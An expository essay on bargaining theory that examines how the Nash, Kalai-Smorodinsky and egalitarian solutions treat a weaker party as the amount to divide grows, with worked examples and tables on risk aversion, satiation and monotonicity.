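# How weak bargainers fare as the total surplus grows

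## What is being divided, and what makes a bargainer weak?

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies how parties divide something they can obtain only by agreeing. For example, a union and an employer bargain over a firm's revenue, two states bargain over the terms of trade, and a small supplier bargains with the one large buyer for its parts. In many such cases, one party is in a weaker position and settles for less. When the amount to divide grows, that party may gain more or less than proportionally, gain nothing, or lose.

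Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of a resource. Without an agreement, the strong party would get 40 units by its own efforts and the weak party would get nothing, so the agreement adds 60 units. If they split those 60 equally, the strong party ends up with 70 units and the weak party with 30.

Suppose the amount grows to 1,000. If the strong party could still get only 40 alone, the agreement adds 960 and the weak party receives half of that, 480, so its share rises from 30% to 48%. If the amount the strong party could get alone has grown in proportion, to 400, the weak party receives 300 and its share stays at 30%. If the strong party could now get 960 alone, the weak party receives 20, less than the 30 it received when the total was 100.

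### The parts of a bargaining problem

Most later work builds on the model in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash measured outcomes in utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, scaled so that an even gamble between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some agreement can produce. With two parties, it is an area on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. Nash assumed this area is convex, meaning it has no dents, because the parties can always agree to let chance decide. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema, so they toss a coin.

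A party's disagreement payoff, d, is what it gets if the parties never reach an agreement. Either party can cause that outcome alone by refusing to agree, but every other point in the feasible set needs the consent of both. A party's ideal payoff, m, is the most it could get while the others get at least their disagreement payoffs. In the 100-unit case, the strong party's ideal payoff is 100, because the weak party's disagreement payoff is 0, and the weak party's ideal payoff is 60. The total, S, is the full amount of the resource. The net surplus is the total minus what the parties would get without an agreement, which here is 100 − 40 − 0 = 60.

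Utility in this sense has no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten does not change the preferences they describe. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them and can only barter. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but this does not show that Bill did better, because their gains are measured on separate, arbitrary scales.

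### The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

In this literature, a solution is a rule that assigns one agreement to every bargaining problem. Theorists usually defend a solution by listing properties that a reasonable rule ought to have, called axioms, and then proving that only that solution has them all.

The Nash solution is the feasible agreement, at least as good for each party as disagreement, that maximises the product of the gains:

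(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash derived his solution from four axioms. Pareto optimality rules out any agreement that could be made better for one party without hurting the other. Under symmetry, parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Under scale invariance, changing the units of one party's utility does not change which agreement is chosen. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that sets the Nash solution apart, requires that if the parties would settle on some agreement, they still settle on it when other agreements become unavailable.

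The proof relies heavily on that last axiom. We can set both disagreement payoffs to zero and choose the units so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because the straight line from (1, 1) to such a point would contain feasible points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set with its edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. On the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, independence makes it the solution there too.

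Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected to independence and put a different axiom in its place. Their solution is the best agreement that gives every party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point towards the pair of ideal payoffs leaves the feasible set. Its distinguishing axiom is individual monotonicity, which the Nash solution can violate. If the feasible set expands and the other party's ideal payoff stays the same, a party must not end up with less. The proof enlarges a small set, whereas Nash's cuts down a large one. With units chosen so that both disagreement payoffs are 0 and both ideal payoffs are 1, the solution is a point with equal utilities, (x, x). The feasible set contains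 a smaller symmetric set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1), where symmetry and Pareto optimality give (x, x). Enlarging this set to the full feasible set doesn't change the ideal payoffs, so neither party may end up with less than x. Since (x, x) is already on the outer edge of the full set, neither can get more without the other getting less, and the solution remains (x, x).

The egalitarian solution, which Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced, is simpler. It is the best agreement that gives every party the same utility gain:

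u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂

The egalitarian solution's distinguishing axiom is strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses from any expansion of the feasible set. This implies resource monotonicity, the property that no party loses when there is more to divide, as long as the disagreement payoffs stay fixed. But the solution is not scale invariant. Equal gains are meaningful only if the parties' units of utility are comparable, so the egalitarian solution needs a common scale, while the other two do not. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sees this as part of a split throughout the theory between treating utilities as meaningless numbers and treating them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

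### Where the three agree

For a single resource that both parties value in direct proportion to its amount, on a common scale, the choice of formula makes no difference. Let party 1 receive x₁ and party 2 the rest, S − x₁. The product (x₁ − d₁)(S − x₁ − d₂) has two factors that always add up to the net surplus, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore gains half the net surplus under the Nash solution. Party 1's ideal payoff is S − d₂, so its maximum possible gain is S − d₁ − d₂, which is the entire net surplus. The same holds for party 2. Equal fractions of equal maximum gains are equal gains, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give each party half. All three come to

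x₁ = d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂) / 2

which is the equal split of the opening example. Nash had already noted the money version: when utility is roughly linear in money, both bargainers make the same money profit.

The agreement ends when utility is curved or the scales differ. Kıbrıs works through an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union while it prepares to join. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, and a breakdown is worth zero to both. In effect they are dividing one unit, and the candidate receives t.

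| Utilities | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear: candidate t, Union 1 − t | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Candidate risk-averse: √t; Union 1 − t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Both risk-averse: √t and √(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both linear, Union's doubled: t and 2(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The bottom row differs from the top one only in the units of the Union's utility. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs are the same in both rows. The egalitarian tariff rises to two thirds because each point of tariff now counts double for the Union, so equal gains leave it with a smaller share.

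### What makes a party weak

Nash assumed that both parties bargain with equal skill and know each other's preferences. As Kıbrıs points out, two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement payoffs have the same solution in this model, however different they are in real life. So a bargainer can be weak only because of the disagreement payoffs, the shape of the feasible set, or some change to the model.

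A low disagreement payoff is the clearest source of weakness. Under the formula for linear utility, a party loses half a unit for each unit its own disagreement payoff falls, and half a unit for each unit its opponent's rises.

Risk aversion also makes a bargainer weak. A risk-averse party prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average, and the square root in the table represents this preference. It lowers the candidate's tariff by 12 to 17 points, depending on the solution. Kıbrıs cites a general theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This gives the parties a reason to understate their risk aversion. If an arbitrator applied the Nash solution to the utilities that the two sides reported, the candidate would get a higher tariff by reporting the linear function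 than the square root, whatever the Union reported.

A party may also have a low formal bargaining weight. Dropping symmetry from Nash's axioms leaves a family of weighted solutions, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

where p is party 1's weight. With linear utility, party 1 simply receives the fraction p of the net surplus on top of its disagreement payoff. A party with weight 0.2 and nothing to fall back on gets 20 units out of 100 and 200 out of 1,000. The weight can stand for voting rights or a contract clause, or for bargaining skill, but the formula itself is silent on where it comes from.

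In models that include time, impatience weakens a bargainer, because a party that suffers more from delay will accept less to avoid it. When there are three or more parties, a party with few possible coalition partners is easy to leave out.

Small or easily satisfied wants are a stranger kind of weakness. A party with no use for more than 50 units will never take 500, but wanting little can help it in bargaining. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) studies a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, 1) and (0, 1), which he finds gives the second party a big advantage. This set can arise when 100 units are divided between a party that values every unit equally and a satiable party, whose utility stops rising at 50. The Nash solution, (½, 1), gives each party 50 units, which is half of the first party's maximum and everything the satiable party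 wants. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (⅔, ⅔), gives the first party about 67 units and the satiable party about 33. Steinerberger proved that, when both utilities run from 0 to 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are never further apart than they are here.

The satiable party has an advantage because the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. At that solution, moving a unit from one party to the other cannot raise the receiver's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the giver's. The last of the satiable party's 50 units makes up 2% of its gain. If there were 1,000 units to divide and the first party held 950, one more unit would add only about 0.1% to the first party's gain, so taking it from the satiable party would lower the product. The risk-averse candidate's utility function is also curved, but it flattens from the very start. Since 1% more tariff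 adds only about 0.5% to its utility, taking a little tariff away lowers its gain by a smaller percentage than it lowers its tariff, which puts it at a disadvantage.

The egalitarian solution can leave much of the resource unused when one party can be satiated. If each unit is worth the same to both parties until one is satiated at 50 units, equal gains stop at 50 units each, and the strict formula leaves 900 of 1,000 units unused. For this reason, Kıbrıs credits the solution only with weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other feasible agreement would make everyone better off.

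### Kinds of growth and measures of gain

"More to divide" can mean several things. The simplest is more of one good, as when 100 units become 1,000 and nothing else changes. The feasible set then expands, and any party that can use the extra units has a higher ideal payoff.

The surplus can also grow through new options that favour one side. For example, a new machine might let the parties produce something that only one of them values. The feasible set then expands mostly along that party's axis, and the other party may end up worse off. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, give an example in which such an expansion raises one party's Nash payoff from 0.7 to 0.8 and cuts the other's from 0.7 to 0.65.

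Growth may instead change the disagreement payoffs along with the total. A technology that makes two parties more productive together often makes at least one of them more productive alone, which is how the weak party in the opening example fell from 30 units to 20. Growth can also improve outside options, which are what a party gets by walking away to a different deal. These may affect the bargain differently from disagreement payoffs.

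Whether a party has gained also depends on the measure. Its absolute payoff is the amount it receives, and its share is that amount as a fraction of the total. A third measure is its utility as a fraction of the utility it would get from having the whole total. For the satiable party, which wants 50 units and has a disagreement payoff of zero, the three measures diverge when the total grows tenfold.

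| Solution and total | Amount received | Share of total | Fraction of own maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, 100 units | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| Nash, 1,000 units | 50 | 5% | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, 100 units | 33.3 | 33% | 67% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, 1,000 units | 47.6 | 4.8% | 95% |

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, this party gains 14 units and gets close to all it wants, but its share of the total drops by about six sevenths. For a party with linear utility and a disagreement payoff of zero, its share of the total equals its fraction of maximum utility, so examples about splitting money tend to hide the difference.

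## If there is simply more of one good to share, does the weaker side gain?

Suppose two parties divide S units of a single good, such as money or water, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. When S grows and nothing else changes, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions never give either party less of the good, as long as each extra unit is worth no more to a party than the one before. However, the weaker party's share of the total can stay constant, shrink towards zero or grow, depending on how each party's utility curves.

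### Why both amounts rise

Let party 1 receive x units and party 2 the remaining S − x, and let both have zero utility when they receive nothing. The Nash solution chooses x to maximise u₁(x) × u₂(S − x), which is the same as maximising log u₁(x) + log u₂(S − x). At the best x, moving a sliver of the good from one party to the other leaves this sum unchanged, so

u₁′(x) / u₁(x) = u₂′(S − x) / u₂(S − x)

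Here u′ is marginal utility, the utility that one more unit adds. Dividing it by u gives a party's percentage gain, the percentage by which one more unit raises its utility. The Nash solution makes the two parties' percentage gains equal.

When utility is concave, meaning that each unit adds no more than the one before, a party's percentage gain from one more unit falls as its amount rises. Suppose S rises from 100 to 110 and party 1 gets no more than before. Party 2 would have at least ten extra units and so a lower percentage gain, while party 1's would be at least as high as before. The two gains would no longer be equal, and giving party 1 some of the new units would raise the product. The same argument holds with the parties swapped, so both must receive more. The party whose percentage gain falls more slowly gets the larger part of each extra unit.

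The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires u₁(x) / u₁(S) = u₂(S − x) / u₂(S), and both parties gain here too because extra units raise utility by a smaller percentage the more a party already has. If the total grew by ten units and party 1 got no more than before, its fraction of its ideal payoff would drop, because the ideal payoff has risen. Party 2 would get at least ten more units. Its utility starts from a smaller amount than its ideal payoff does, so it would rise by at least as large a percentage. Party 2's fraction therefore could not drop, and the two fractions would differ. For the egalitarian solution, Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* calls the result obvious, because if two utilities always stay equal, any change must help both parties or hurt both.

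Chun and Thomson (1988), in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, established the result for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions with two parties and one good. It fails with two or more goods. Chun and Thomson also found that another well-known solution, proposed by Perles and Maschler in 1981, can make a party lose even with one good.

In the Perles-Maschler solution, each party starts from its favourite agreement and concedes towards the other along the edge of the feasible set. The distance along a straight stretch of the edge is the square root of the product of one party's utility gain and the other's loss, and the parties meet halfway by this measure. Suppose party 1 values its first 12 units at 1 each and later units at ¼ each, while party 2 values its first 12 units at 1 each and has no use for more.

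With 20 units, the edge runs from utilities of (8, 12) through (12, 8) to (14, 0). The first stretch has length √(4 × 4) = 4 and the second √(2 × 8) = 4, so the parties meet at the corner and party 2 gets 8 units. With 24 units, the edge is a single line from (12, 12) to (15, 0), and its midpoint gives party 2 only 6 units. The parties are now dividing only the 12 units that party 1 values at ¼ each, and the rule splits them equally. By contrast, party 2 goes from 10 units to 12 under the Nash solution, and from 9.2 to 10 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

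The result also depends on the assumption of concave utility. Suppose party 1 values each unit at 1, while party 2 wants to run a machine that needs 50 units. Party 2 values smaller amounts at 1 per unit, but 50 units at 500. With 50 units to divide, giving each party 25 yields the largest product of utilities. With 60, giving party 2 its 50 units yields a product of 10 × 500 = 5,000, against 900 for an equal split, so party 1 drops from 25 units to 10.

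This loss disappears if the parties can leave the decision to chance, as Nash assumed. With 50 units, they would toss a coin for the whole amount, which gives party 1 an average of 25. With 60 units, they would agree on a 60% chance that party 2 gets the 50 it needs and a 40% chance that party 1 takes everything, which raises party 1's average to 30. Where a lottery is ruled out, as it may be for a water supply or a budget, the weaker party is not protected from the loss.

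### What decides the share

Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage by which utility rises when a party has 1% more of the good. It equals the percentage gain from one unit times the number of units the party holds. Writing e₁ and e₂ for the two elasticities, the Nash condition becomes

x / (S − x) = e₁ / e₂

The two parties' amounts are therefore in the same ratio as their elasticities. Linear utility has an elasticity of 1 at every amount, and concave utility has an elasticity of 1 or less. The party with the lower elasticity gets the smaller share, and growth in the total changes that share only if it changes the ratio of the elasticities.

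With u = xᵃ, the elasticity is a at every amount, so party 1's Nash share is a₁ / (a₁ + a₂) whatever the total. The risk-averse candidate in the tariff example, who has utility √x while the other party's utility is linear, therefore gets one third at every total. Its Kalai-Smorodinsky share is also constant, but its egalitarian share rises. If the two utilities are on a common scale, the egalitarian solution gives this party 1 unit out of 2, 4 out of 6, 9 out of 12 and 100 out of 110. Its utility rises so slowly with each unit that it needs most of the extra units to match the other party's utility.

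With u = 1 − exp(−kx), utility levels off, and a higher k makes it level off sooner. Let party 1 have k = 4 and party 2 have k = 1. The Nash condition is then 4 / (exp(4x) − 1) = 1 / (exp(S − x) − 1), which has these solutions:

| Total | Party 1's amount | Party 1's share | Fraction of own maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 48% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 37% | 79% |
| 5 | 1.27 | 25% | 99% |
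| 20 | 4.28 | 21% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 20.28 | 20% | almost 100% |

When the total is very small, both utility curves are nearly straight, so the parties split it almost equally. When the total is large, one more unit lowers party 1's percentage gain as much as four more units lower party 2's. Party 1 therefore gets one of every five extra units, and its share approaches 20%. Party 1 always gains as the total grows, but for most of the growth its gain is less than proportional to the total's, and by then extra units are of little use to it.

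A weak party's share can also rise. When the party with utility √x bargains with one whose utility is 1 − exp(−x), it gets about 35% of a total of 0.28, where the opponent's utility is still almost linear. Its share rises to 48% of 2.1 units, 77% of 13 and 95% of 105 as the opponent's utility approaches its upper limit.

### Does risk aversion make a party weak?

Bargaining theorists usually discuss these curves in terms of risk aversion, because in Nash's framework each curve also describes a party's attitude to gambles. One party is more risk-averse than another if its utility is a concave function of the other's. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that risk aversion in this sense weakens a bargainer under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

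Under the Nash solution, the more risk-averse party gets fewer units because extra concavity lowers its percentage gain in utility from one more unit at every amount, so that gain matches the opponent's at a smaller share. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum utility. When both utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the more concave curve lies above the other, so the more risk-averse party reaches any given fraction with fewer units. The theorem applies at each total separately, so it does not show whether the disadvantage grows or shrinks as the total rises.

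The theorem also requires one party to be more risk-averse over the entire range of outcomes. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that the result no longer holds if this is even slightly untrue. A party can be more risk-averse than another about every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. In the Nash solution, a party's bargaining strength depends on its attitude to outcomes worse than the expected agreement.

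If a small firm needs one unit to survive, its first unit might be worth 100 to it and every later unit 1. Against an opponent with linear utility, the Nash solution gives the firm 1 unit out of 100. A party with utility √x would get 33, although that party is more risk-averse than the firm about any gamble between amounts above one unit. The firm does worse because it has so much to lose if negotiations break down.

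As the total grows from 100 to 1,000 units, this firm's share rises from 1% to 45%. It gets about 50 units out of 200 and 450 out of 1,000. Once the firm has its first unit, another one raises its utility by about 1%. Giving up a unit lowers the opponent's utility by slightly more than 1% when it holds 99 units, but by only 0.1% when it holds 999. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the firm more, especially when the total is small. The firm gets 33 units out of 100 and 476 out of 1,000 under that solution.

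It is odd that risk aversion affects how people divide a sum that involves no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, discuss Roth's suggestion that the risk comes from each party's uncertainty about what the other will do. They object that the model does not include the probabilities that bargaining will break down because of this uncertainty. They then rework the problem using the economist Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which people value sure money in direct proportion to its amount, and those who dislike risk give less weight to the probabilities of favourable outcomes.

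In that theory, if both parties are risk-averse, making one more risk-averse does not change the Nash division. They split any total equally because each values sure money linearly. If both enjoy risk, the solution involves a gamble, and a party that becomes fonder of risk does worse, which is the reverse of the classical result. This suggests that the falling share in the table above comes from the declining value of extra units, and that a party that merely dislikes gambles need not fall behind as the total grows.

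Risk aversion can even be an advantage. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) studied agreements that may be gambles, as when two firms share the costs of drilling for oil. If the deal might leave a party worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will sign, and they showed that the Nash solution can provide those terms. Osborne found another exception in a model where each side holds out, hoping the other will give in, without knowing the other's preferences. In that model, a party's greater risk aversion may hurt its opponent, and a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

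### A party that wants only ten units

Satiation is the extreme case of declining value. Suppose one party values each of its first ten units equally and has no use for more, while the other has linear utility. The Nash solution splits the good equally until the total reaches 20. Beyond that, the satiable party gets ten units and the other party gets the rest. If S is the total and x is the satiable party's share, the Kalai-Smorodinsky condition for totals of ten or more is x / 10 = (S − x) / S, so the satiable party receives 10S / (S + 10).

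| Total | Nash: units | Nash: share | Nash: satisfaction | Kalai-Smorodinsky: units | Kalai-Smorodinsky: share | Kalai-Smorodinsky: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 6.7 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 100% | 9.1 | 9.1% | 91% |

Satisfaction here means the party's utility as a fraction of what it would get from ten units. As with the party that wanted 50 units, this party's share of the total falls sharply while its satisfaction approaches or reaches 100%. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, satisfaction approaches 100% slowly, and the total has to reach 990 units before the party is 99% satisfied.

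This problem has the same form as a bankruptcy in which one creditor is owed 10 and another is owed at least as much as the firm has left. Dagan and Volij (1993) showed in *The Bankruptcy Problem* that applying bargaining solutions to bankruptcies yields several old rules for paying creditors. Here, the Nash solution pays both creditors equal amounts until it has paid the smaller claim in full. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution pays each creditor the same fraction of the most that creditor could get. The smaller creditor therefore gets more under the Nash solution at any total above 10, though at 100 the difference is less than one unit.

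The example assumes that a party with as much as it wants can leave the rest to the other. If the parties have to use up everything, as when two employees divide a fixed number of working hours, an increase in the total can give them more than they want. *Resource-monotonic solutions to the problem of fair division when preferences are single-peaked* (1994) points out that requiring everyone to benefit from an increase makes no sense in such cases. It instead considers requiring that an increase affect everyone in the same direction, for better or worse, and finds that efficient rules can meet this requirement.

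### Equal gains or equal sacrifices

In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2021) describes a negotiation in which his company was the weaker party. Its partner was 2,000 times larger and could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together would save $5 million. The partner argued that the money would change the lives of the people at the small company but be too little for the large one to disclose publicly. It proposed taking $4 million and leaving $1 million for the small company, to give both sides about the same gain in utility.

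Nalebuff's side replied that if the money mattered so little to the partner, giving it up should be easy. Compared with getting the whole $5 million, the small company would give up $1 million and the partner $4 million, and each would lose about the same utility. The partner eventually bought the company.

Both proposals fit the assumption that a dollar is worth four times as much to the small company. Equal gains then give it 20% of any saving, and equal sacrifices give it 80%. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are unaffected by the difference in scale and give each side $2.5 million. Moulin points out a related weakness of rules that equalise utilities, which is that a party benefits by making its own utility scale look smaller. This does not work under the Nash solution. Pleading indifference to money, as the large partner did, works only if the parties have accepted equal gains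 as the standard.

A larger saving could bring the two proposals closer together. Suppose a dollar is worth four times as much to the small company as to the other side, but only for the first $5 million the small company receives. After that, a dollar is worth the same to both. With $100 million to divide, equal gains would give the small company $42.5 million and equal sacrifices would give it $50 million. Its need for money would hardly affect the division under either proposal.

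In Nalebuff's second example, the Nash solution also depends on the choice of perspective. Abe and Bea are dividing one serving of broccoli, of which Bea wants all and Abe wants only two thirds. The usual Nash solution gives each half a serving, which is 75% of what Abe wants and 50% of what Bea wants. If one instead applies Nash's axioms to what each sacrifices relative to their ideal share, both give up a third of a serving. Abe then gets a third, half of what he wants, and Bea gets two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Abe 0.4 of a serving from either perspective, and both are 60% satisfied.

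Abe is in the position of the satiable ten-unit party when the total is 15. Under the sacrifice version of the Nash solution, each side gives up five units relative to its ideal, whatever the total. The satiable party therefore gets 5 units out of 10, 5 out of 20 and 5 out of 100, and gains nothing as the total grows.

Nalebuff rejects this version because it relies on comparisons with agreements that Abe would refuse. He also objects to the usual Nash solution, in which the independence axiom gives Abe half because he would have received half if he had wanted the whole serving. Abe therefore gets credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted. Nalebuff would apply independence only when both parties' ideal payoffs stay the same and no option leaves anyone worse off than disagreement. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) restates the axiom differently and obtains an extension of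 the Nash solution that does give the same answer from both perspectives.

Under Nalebuff's weaker axioms and a continuity condition, any solution must lie between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the agreement that maximises the sum of the parties' satisfactions, each measured from 0 to 1. That sum is largest when the ten-unit party gets all ten units, because each unit adds more to its satisfaction than it takes from the other party's (10 percentage points against 1 when the total is 100). The ten-unit party therefore gets at least 6.7 units out of 20 and at least 9.1 out of 100. The choice among these solutions matters less to it as the total grows.

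## Can growth leave one side worse off?

Growth can leave a party worse off under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, even if the old agreement is still available and the disagreement payoffs have not changed. Extra units of a single good hurt neither party if each unit is worth less than the last, but a new option that mainly helps one party, a better technology on one side, or a larger supply of a second good can make the other party worse off.

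### What monotonicity requires

Monotonicity axioms rule out such losses when the disagreement payoffs are fixed, but they differ in which expansions of the feasible set they cover. Strong monotonicity covers every expansion, while individual monotonicity protects a party only when the other party's ideal payoff stays the same. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) uses an even weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, which applies only when no party's ideal payoff changes.

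Strong monotonicity implies resource monotonicity because, if the parties can throw away unwanted goods, more goods always mean a larger feasible set. The reverse is not true, because a feasible set can also expand when someone finds a better use for the same goods.

### New options for one party

Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), with party 1's utility written first. The set is symmetric, and all three solutions choose (0.75, 0.75). New options then expand the set, moving its corners to (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any positive utility party 1 gets, the most party 2 can get is now higher than before.

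The Nash solution nevertheless moves to (1, 0.7), so party 2's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both parties' payoffs to about 0.77, because both ideal payoffs are still 1.

Party 2 loses because it now gives up less utility for each unit party 1 gains. In the old set, party 2 lost three units of utility for each unit party 1 gained above 0.75. In the new set, it loses 0.3. Starting from (0.77, 0.77), a 1% gain for party 1 reduces party 2's utility by only 0.3%, so the product of the gains keeps rising until party 1 reaches its maximum. The expansion allowed both parties to gain, but it also changed how much utility one party loses when the other gains, and here the second effect is larger.

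The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the opposite weakness. Suppose two neighbours, parties 1 and 2, share two plots of land and each can farm at most one. The feasible set is a square with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and both solutions give each party one plot. Party 1 then buys a machine that would let it farm both plots, which adds the point (2, 0). The Nash solution stays at (1, 1), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (4/3, 2/3) because party 1's ideal payoff has doubled. Each party now gets two thirds of its ideal payoff, so party 2 loses a third of a plot.

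One can defend either answer. The machine does not affect the Nash solution because of the independence axiom, under which an option that the parties would not choose makes no difference. Thomson's survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) describes an old criticism of that axiom by Luce and Raiffa. Their point was that if the options that disappear mostly favoured one party, the agreement should arguably shift against that party. By the same reasoning, party 1 should get something when options that favour it appear.

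A solution that protects both parties from every expansion has to give up weak Pareto optimality, symmetry or scale invariance. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, considers all solutions with these three properties. Among them, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity. Any strongly monotonic solution must also satisfy individual monotonicity, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only candidate, and the two plots show that it is not strongly monotonic.

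### More of a second good

In both examples so far, the amount of resources stayed the same. Chun and Thomson found that increasing it can also hurt a party when there are two or more goods.

Suppose a farm and a village share 12 units of fuel and some tractor time. The farm gets one unit of utility from each unit of tractor time that it can match with a unit of fuel. The village burns fuel for heat, gets one unit of utility from each unit of fuel, and has no use for tractors. If a is fuel and b is tractor time, the utilities are

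u₁ = min(a₁, b₁) and u₂ = a₂

With only 3 units of tractor time, the farm cannot use more than 3 units of fuel. The Nash solution gives it those 3 and leaves the village 9. When tractor time rises to 12, the farm can use all 12 units of fuel, and the Nash solution splits the fuel equally. The village's share falls from 9 units to 6 because the two parties have more tractor time.

| Solution | Farm and village, 3 units of tractor time | Farm and village, 12 units of tractor time |
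|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3 and 9 | 6 and 6 |
| Nash, farm has two thirds of the weight | 3 and 9 | 8 and 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.4 and 9.6 | 6 and 6 |
| Egalitarian | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Leximin | 3 and 9 | 6 and 6 |

The less bargaining weight the village has, the more it loses. With four fifths of the weight, it gets 9.6 units both before and after, because the farm was already settling for less fuel than its tractors could use. With half the weight the village drops from 9 units to 6, with a third from 9 to 4, and with a tenth from 9 to 1.2. While tractor time was scarce, a weak village did almost as well as a strong one because the farm had no reason to press for more fuel, but the extra tractor time gives the farm a reason to do so.

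Moulin gives an example in which both parties use both goods. Jones needs two units of good B for each unit of A, and Smith needs two units of A for each unit of B. With 12 units of each good, they each get a utility of 8. If the supply of B doubles, Jones rises to 12 and Smith falls to 6 under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. A rule that maximised the sum of utilities would give Jones 24 and Smith nothing. Under the egalitarian solution, both stay at 8 and throw the additional B away.

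### Kalai's theorem and its price

The egalitarian solution is the only one in the table that never cuts the village's payoff. Kalai showed that if the parties can always throw utility away, it is the only solution that is weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric and strongly monotonic (neither party loses when more payoffs become feasible).

To prove this, set the disagreement payoffs to zero and let (e, e) be the best feasible point with equal utilities. Because the parties can throw utility away, the feasible set contains the square with corners at (0, 0), (e, 0), (e, e) and (0, e). For the square alone, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality leave (e, e) as the only possible solution. Expanding the square to the full feasible set must not hurt either party, so both must get at least e. In most cases, no other feasible point gives both of them that much, so (e, e) is the solution.

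The exception is a set in which one party could get more than e without the other getting less, as the village could when tractor time was scarce. We can add a slightly better equal point, (e + ε, e + ε), to such a set. In the larger set, neither party can get more than e + ε unless the other gets less, so this point is the solution. By strong monotonicity, neither party received more than e + ε in the original set. Since ε can be as small as we like, both received exactly e.

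If symmetry is not required, the gains can stay in some other fixed ratio. This gives Kalai's family of proportional solutions, which offer another way to represent a weak bargainer. If the farm always gains twice as much as the village, the village gets 1.5 units of fuel when tractor time is scarce and 4 when it is plentiful. With a third of the weight in the Nash solution, the village would instead fall from 9 units to 4. The proportional solution avoids this loss by giving the village much less fuel when tractor time is scarce.

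The egalitarian solution avoids a loss in the same way. It gives the village 3 units at first and leaves 6 of the 12 units of fuel unused, although the village could burn them without making the farm worse off. It is hard to see why the two parties would stick to such an agreement. The usual fix is the leximin solution, which makes the lowest payoff as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This solution is efficient because it lets the village burn the spare fuel, but the village then starts at 9 and falls to 6 when the tractors arrive.

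The other drawback is that equal gains require a common scale of utility. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in effect counts each party's ideal payoff as 1, so its scale changes whenever an ideal payoff changes. This is why party 1's machine left its neighbour with less land. A scale that stayed fixed as the feasible set grew would have prevented the loss.

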